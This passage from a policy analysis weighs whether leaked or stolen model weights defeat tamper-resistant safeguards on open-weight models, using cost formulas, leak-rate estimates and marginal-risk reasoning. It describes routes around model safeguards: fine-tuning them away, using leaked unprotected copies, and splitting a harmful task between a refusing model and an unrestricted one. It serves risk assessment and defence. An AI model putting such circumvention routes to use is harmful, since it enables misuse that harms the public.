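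Firefox's developers could still make the task harder by shortening the delay before users receive a fix, or by using newer models to find and repair more flaws themselves. An old model's value for hacking therefore depends on how quickly its targets improve. Lohn notes that many organisations are slow to install patches because some systems can't easily be restarted. A two-year-old model may fail against a well-run company but succeed against a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

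Old copies probably stay dangerous for longer in biology. Instructions that would help someone produce a known virus in 2026 would probably still help in 2036, because the virus's properties do not change when a better AI model comes out. Vaccines and stricter checks by companies that sell DNA could reduce the danger, but they take much longer to introduce than a software update.

How long a copied model can cause harm is different from how long it gives an attacker help that open models can't. If closed models first become able to help with a task in January and open models follow in June, a closed model stolen in January gives the thief a five-month lead on that task. One stolen in July gives no lead on it, even if the model is far ahead on everything else, unless the open models have safeguards that are expensive to remove.

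## Does an unprotected copy defeat a tamper-resistant release?

Safeguards that are expensive to remove give an attacker a reason to look for a copied model without them. The argument that such copies limit what tamper resistance can achieve has three premises:

1. An unprotected copy of a model exists outside its developer's control.
2. The copy is at least as useful for the attacker's harmful task as the protected open model.
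3. The attacker can obtain and run the copy for less than it would cost to tamper with the protected model and run that instead.

If all of this is true, and the attacker knows about the copy and chooses the easier route, the safeguard does not stop that attacker. A copy can count as unprotected even if it has had ordinary refusal training, because removing that training takes almost no effort.

The conclusion applies to only one attacker and one task. A copy that helps a hobbyist write fraudulent messages may be useless for designing a virus, and a copy on an intelligence service's servers does not help anyone else. Anyone claiming that tamper resistance is useless in general would have to show that the premises hold for most of the attackers and tasks that worry developers.

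### How well the known cases fit

The leaks of LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's image model are good evidence that weights can become public and that people without much money can then run them. They are weaker evidence of how useful a leaked copy is to attackers, because attackers at the time had no tamper-resistant model of similar ability to compare it with.

Miqu comes closest to meeting all three premises. It was cheap to run and, in early users' tests, about as good as Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. There is no sign that Mixtral had a durable safeguard, but if it had one and Miqu did not, hobbyists could have avoided the safeguard by downloading Miqu.

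There is no public evidence that anyone has an unauthorised copy of any of the best closed models. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen copies would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "potentially without any of the mitigations". This is a reasonable inference from how weights work, but it isn't based on an actual theft. A state may already secretly have such a copy, in which case the argument applies to that state and anyone it shares the copy with.

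A safeguard that damages the protected model can also make an old copy more useful by comparison. TAR left its model far worse at school mathematics than the largest LLaMA model, which had leaked more than a year before Meta released the model that TAR modified. The tests may have differed in their details, but the gap is large enough that an attacker who needed simple arithmetic would have done better with the leaked model.

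Attackers can also combine models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers have access to a weaker open model without safeguards and a stronger closed model with extensive safety training, and treats the two as complementary. An attacker could give the stronger model the parts of a task that look harmless and the weaker model the parts that the stronger one would refuse. The same approach could work with a tamper-resistant model and an older leaked one. For example, if a developer had filtered virology out of its open model's training data, that model might still write the software for an experiment while the leaked one supplied the missing facts.

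The leaked model would then need to match the protected one only on the steps that the safeguard blocks. If those steps are also the hardest, an old copy will probably fail at them, and the safeguard will still work.

Some attackers accept a much weaker model to avoid refusals. WormGPT is a criminal chatbot reportedly based on GPT-J, and Metta and colleagues consider its lack of ChatGPT's safeguards its most important feature. But it is only one product, and its seller had an interest in exaggerating what it could do, so it is stronger evidence of demand for unrestricted models than of their usefulness.

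### What the attacker pays

The part of the argument that concerns money can be written as a formula. If the copy and the protected model are equally useful and cost the same to run, an attacker's total cost is

$$C = \min(C_{\text{tamper}},\, C_{\text{acquire}}) + C_{\text{run}}$$

Here $C_{\text{tamper}}$ is the cost of removing the open model's safeguards, $C_{\text{acquire}}$ is the cost of getting an unprotected copy, and $C_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of running either model. The acquisition cost includes the time needed to find a copy and check that it is genuine. If no copy exists or the attacker cannot get one, the acquisition cost is infinite.

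Suppose it costs $200 to tamper with an open model and $300 to run it for some harmful task, for a total of $500. The developer then adds a durable safeguard that raises the tampering cost to $200,000. The table shows the new totals in three hypothetical cases.

| Case | Lone attacker | State |
|---|---|---|
| No unprotected copy exists | $200,300 | $200,300 |
| The state holds a private copy | $200,300 | $300 |
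| A public copy exists, and finding and checking it costs $200 | $500 | $500 |

The lone attacker's cost returns to its old level only with the public copy. The private copy saves the state $200,000, before subtracting what it spent on the theft. That is a small saving for an organisation that could, by RAND's estimate, spend $10 million on a single operation. The safeguard would not have stopped such a state anyway, so it loses little of its value when the state gets a copy.

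Outsiders can still use a private copy if its holder sells access. If a criminal group charged $5,000, the lone attacker's total cost would be $5,300, more than ten times the original cost but far below the cost of tampering.

Attackers can also train their own model. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers with enough computing power to do this, but the cost of training still limits the protection a safeguard can provide. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimated in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that renting the processors to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million. Even a perfect safeguard on one of those models could not raise an attacker's cost much above that. A comparable public copy would reduce the attacker's cost to a few hundred dollars.

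The formula treats each attacker separately, but attackers can share a tampered model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. It points out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. In the example, one group willing to spend $200,000 could bring the cost back to about $500 for everyone else. Publishing an altered copy of the protected model has the same effect as a leak and doesn't require breaking into a company.

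For most real models, nobody outside the company knows how much effort tampering takes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models did not include tests against tampering. It warns that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whatever tests they choose. An impressive claim about durability may therefore be poor evidence that a model resists tampering, whether or not a leaked copy exists.

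### How long protection might last

A public leak ends the protection only from the time it happens. Suppose that leaks of comparable unprotected models occur at a constant monthly rate $h$. The chance that none has occurred by month $t$ is $e^{-ht}$, so the expected protected time over the first $T$ months after a release is

$$\int_0^T e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-hT}}{h}$$

Over 24 months, a rate of 2 percent a month gives about 19 months of protection on average, and a rate of 10 percent gives about 9. Both rates are illustrative. If a comparable copy is already public when the developer releases its model, the protected time is zero.

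The historical record is only a weak check on these rates. No leading developer's best closed model had a confirmed public leak in the 44 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and November 2026. If such leaks occurred at a rate of 10 percent a month, the chance of seeing none in that time would be $e^{-4.4}$, or about 1 percent. At 2 percent a month, it would be about 41 percent. The higher rate therefore looks unlikely for these models, but the record is consistent with a rate of 2 percent or much less.

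The relevant rate could be higher, though. Protected open models would probably trail the best closed ones, so an older closed model, or one from a smaller company with weaker security, could be about as capable. The rate would have to include leaks of those models too.

There is also no reason to expect a constant rate of leaks. The rate might rise as more companies develop equally capable models, each with its own unprotected checkpoints, or fall as people lose interest in older models. Leaks can come in clusters, for example if several developers use software with the same flaw.

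The timing of the risk matters less than its overall level. If the leak rate rose steadily from zero to 4 percent a month over the two years, the total chance of a leak would be the same as with a constant 2 percent, and the expected protected time would be about 21 months instead of 19. If the rate fell steadily from 4 percent to zero, the expected protected time would be about 18 months. Whether the rate is 2 or 10 percent matters much more, and the evidence on that is poor.

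Protection can also end because someone finds a cheap way to remove the safeguard. If such discoveries occur at a constant rate $b$, independently of leaks, the expected protected time becomes

$$\frac{1 - e^{-(h+b)T}}{h+b}$$

With a leak rate of 2 percent and a discovery rate of 10 percent, this comes to about 7.9 months out of 24. Preventing every leak would raise it only to 9.1 months. When safeguards are this fragile, developers gain more by improving them than by preventing leaks.

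The experience with TAR suggests that newly discovered attacks are currently a bigger problem than leaks, since Qi and colleagues showed how to defeat it about four months after it was first published. One method is not enough to estimate a rate, but *TamperBench* also found that every safeguard it tested failed. Another reason leaks may not be the main problem today is that, in July 2026, Hugging Face was openly hosting more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

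### Objections to the argument

Leading models rarely leak, as far as anyone can tell, which is good evidence that leaks have not already made tamper resistance pointless. This record is less reassuring about the future, because a single public leak is enough to defeat a model's safeguards and the developer cannot undo it.

Thieves may also keep the stolen weights to themselves. If they do, the safeguard still works against everyone else, including the people with the fewest resources to remove it. A private theft of a leading closed model could be very dangerous, but that danger would exist even if nobody had ever released an open model. The theft undermines tamper resistance mainly if the thief sells access or loses control of the copy.

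Leaked models also fall behind newer ones, so safeguards on a new model are still useful for tasks that the leaked model cannot do. If a leaked model can handle tasks up to a difficulty of 60 on some scale, and a new protected model can handle tasks up to 70, the safeguard matters for tasks between 60 and 70. It has little value for easier tasks, as long as people can still get the leaked files and those tasks remain worth doing. This distinction is most important in biology.

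Finding an authentic copy takes some skill. Bengio and colleagues say that removing a model from hosting sites creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though determined ones can still find copies elsewhere. Fake uploads make the search harder, but published checksums would help. Someone who can't verify a checksum probably couldn't tamper with a protected model either, so these obstacles don't necessarily make tampering the easier choice.

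The argument is strongest where a leak affects other developers. A public leak from one developer gives attackers a way around every other developer's safeguards at that level of ability, including those on models released later. Suppose five developers hold comparable unprotected models, each with a 0.4 percent monthly leak rate. The combined rate is 2 percent, which gives about 19 months of protection over two years. If carelessness raises one developer's rate to 8.4 percent, the combined rate rises to 10 percent and everyone's protection falls to about 9 months.

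*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a similar problem with deliberate releases, where one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In both cases, a developer that spends heavily on protection depends on the decisions of companies that may not do the same.

Even then, a leak bypasses the safeguards only for tasks that the leaked model can do. A leaked programming model would not bypass safeguards on biological knowledge, and neither would a leaked model whose developer had filtered that knowledge out of its training data.

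### Marginal risk

Comparing a protected model with an existing copy is one way to assess its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge open models by the risk they add compared with closed models, existing technologies or another suitable baseline. A model that gives an attacker only biological facts already on Wikipedia, for example, may have low marginal risk even though those facts could help someone cause harm.

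Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They assessed seven studies against this standard, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk.

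They also judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, partly because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgment dates from February 2024 and is weak evidence about much more capable models like GLM-5.3. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and evidence of actual harm. They noted that people would go on misusing the image models that were already public even if future models had robust safeguards. This is essentially the argument about unprotected copies, applied to models that developers had released on purpose.

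Kapoor and colleagues do not express marginal risk as a formula, but one helps to show what a leak changes. Let $H(B)$ be the expected harm when attackers have only the models in the baseline $B$. Adding a protected model $p$ creates a marginal risk of

$$H(B \cup \{p\}) - H(B)$$

If $u$ is the same model without the durable safeguard, the benefit of protecting it is

$$H(B \cup \{u\}) - H(B \cup \{p\})$$

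Suppose the expected harm is 100 units without the release, 105 with the protected model and 130 with the unprotected one. The protected release adds 5 units of harm, and the safeguard prevents 25. If a comparable model leaks first, the expected harm without the release might already be 130. Releasing either version might then add almost nothing, so the safeguard would prevent almost nothing.

A public leak would therefore weaken both the case for protecting a comparable model and the case for withholding it. Tse and colleagues accept the underlying principle that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Z.AI has a commercial interest in that principle because it publishes models that often trail the best closed ones. The principle is still sound, but people can misuse it by overstating how accessible the alternatives are.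 Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with those alternatives.

The choice of baseline matters even more with leaks. An analyst should include an existing public copy in the baseline, but should include a private copy only for its holder and the holder's customers. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines, so an analyst could also ask how much risk a release would add if a leak occurred next year. Treating that leak as if it had already happened would be a mistake, because the safeguard could prevent harm in the meantime.

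Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised the expected harm by 5 percent over the one before, the total would rise by

$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

Each developer could truthfully say that its model had added little. Bengio and colleagues warn about this pattern, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly check whether the cumulative trend should change their release standards. A leak can start the same process by giving the next developer a higher baseline for comparison.

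Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework does not compare the benefits of a release with its risks, cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of, and does not get companies to coordinate. The lack of coordination matters particularly for leaks, because a developer's own analysis gives it no control over how well other companies guard their weights.

### What tamper-resistance researchers claim

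An unprotected copy does not contradict the main technical claim about TAR, which is about how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives. Tamirisa and colleagues' threat model leaves out other models the attacker might obtain.

Their broader hopes are more vulnerable. They describe tamper resistance as a valuable tool for regulators and developers because it could ease the dilemma of open models being useful for both good and harm. Whether it does depends on what else attackers can use. If a comparable unprotected model were public, a safeguard could pass every technical test and still do almost nothing to reduce harm.

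Other documents mostly set goals for the models themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names greater resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a key goal for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues describe the aim as making a safeguard so hard to remove that the work involved is closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Both are reasonable research goals, and a leak would reduce the benefit of achieving them without making them harder to achieve.

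Tamirisa and colleagues also give a legal reason for tamper resistance. They argue that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a company could be liable if its model is easy to turn to harmful purposes. A leak at another company would not obviously remove that duty. The developer could argue that its model made no difference because the attacker could have used the leaked one, but this would be harder to argue if the attacker had in fact used the developer's model. A company may therefore have good reason to protect its releases even when the protection does little for public safety.

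### Whether protection encourages theft

If open models become harder to misuse, closed models without durable safeguards could become more attractive to steal. A simple cost comparison suggests this effect would usually be small. RAND's rough limit for one operation by a criminal group is $1 million. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, which is an invented figure, the group would spend an average of $10 million to get a copy. Paying $200,000 to tamper with the open model would make more sense.

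Selling access doesn't change this, because the group could tamper with the open model once and sell access to the result. Theft would be cheaper only if removing the safeguard cost more than $10 million. That is more than the estimated cost of training the Llama 2 models, so the group could train its own model of that size instead. The calculation would be different for a leading model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, if anyone could build such a strong safeguard into it.

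Insiders are the exception, because an employee with access to the weights may be able to copy them for very little money. Buyers would have little reason to pay the employee more than $200 if they could remove the safeguards of a comparable open model for that amount, but they might pay almost $200,000 if removal cost that much. Durable safeguards on open models could therefore increase the reward for an insider, even if they did not change the plans of outside criminals.

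Durable safeguards on open models could also keep a stolen model valuable for longer. At present, a thief's advantage in harmful tasks ends once open models catch up. The safeguards would extend that advantage until someone defeated them or leaked another copy.

These arguments rest on reasoning alone. There is no evidence that tamper resistance has motivated a theft, and there could hardly be any yet, because no major developer is known to have released a model with TAR-style training. Thieves already have stronger reasons to want leading closed models. Bengio and colleagues say these models are attractive because they cost a lot to develop and are more capable. Neither reason depends on how well developers protect open models.

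### Why weight security and tamper resistance depend on each other

The cost formula also shows why protecting open and closed models separately may achieve little. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally useful for some task. The table gives an attacker's lowest cost, excluding running costs, when each is weakly or strongly protected.

| | Getting the closed model's weights costs $1,000 | Getting the closed model's weights costs $5 million |
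|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the open model costs $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Tampering with the open model costs $200,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Better security for the closed model does not raise the attacker's cost as long as the open model's safeguards can be removed for $200. If the closed weights are easy to get, a durable safeguard on the open model raises the cost only to $1,000. The cost rises to $200,000 only when both models are well protected.

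Guarding the weights of the best closed models, which are several months ahead of open ones, keeps the newest abilities away from attackers even if every open model is easy to alter. Tamper resistance has less value on its own because it depends on other developers guarding their weights for as long as the protected model remains useful to attackers.

Better security would help most where leaks are frequent. If developers cut the leak rate from 10 to 5 percent a month, the expected protected time over two years would rise from about 9 to 14 months. Cutting it from 2 to 1 percent would add only about two months, from 19 to 21. These figures don't include the chance that someone defeats the safeguard directly.

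A developer that releases a tamper-resistant model should first secure its own earlier checkpoints, which lack the safeguard. It can encrypt or delete them without waiting for other companies. It can also give people access in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let approved security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave wider access through an online service, and released the weights last. Z.AI did this because of the model's potential for misuse, but the same order would help protect an unfinished version from a leak.

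The risk also depends on security across the industry. Bengio and colleagues expect some of the necessary security improvements to take years, and add that companies lack governments' classified information about threats. For some years, a developer that releases a tamper-resistant model will therefore have to assume that a capable state could get a comparable model without safeguards, and hope that no such copy becomes public.
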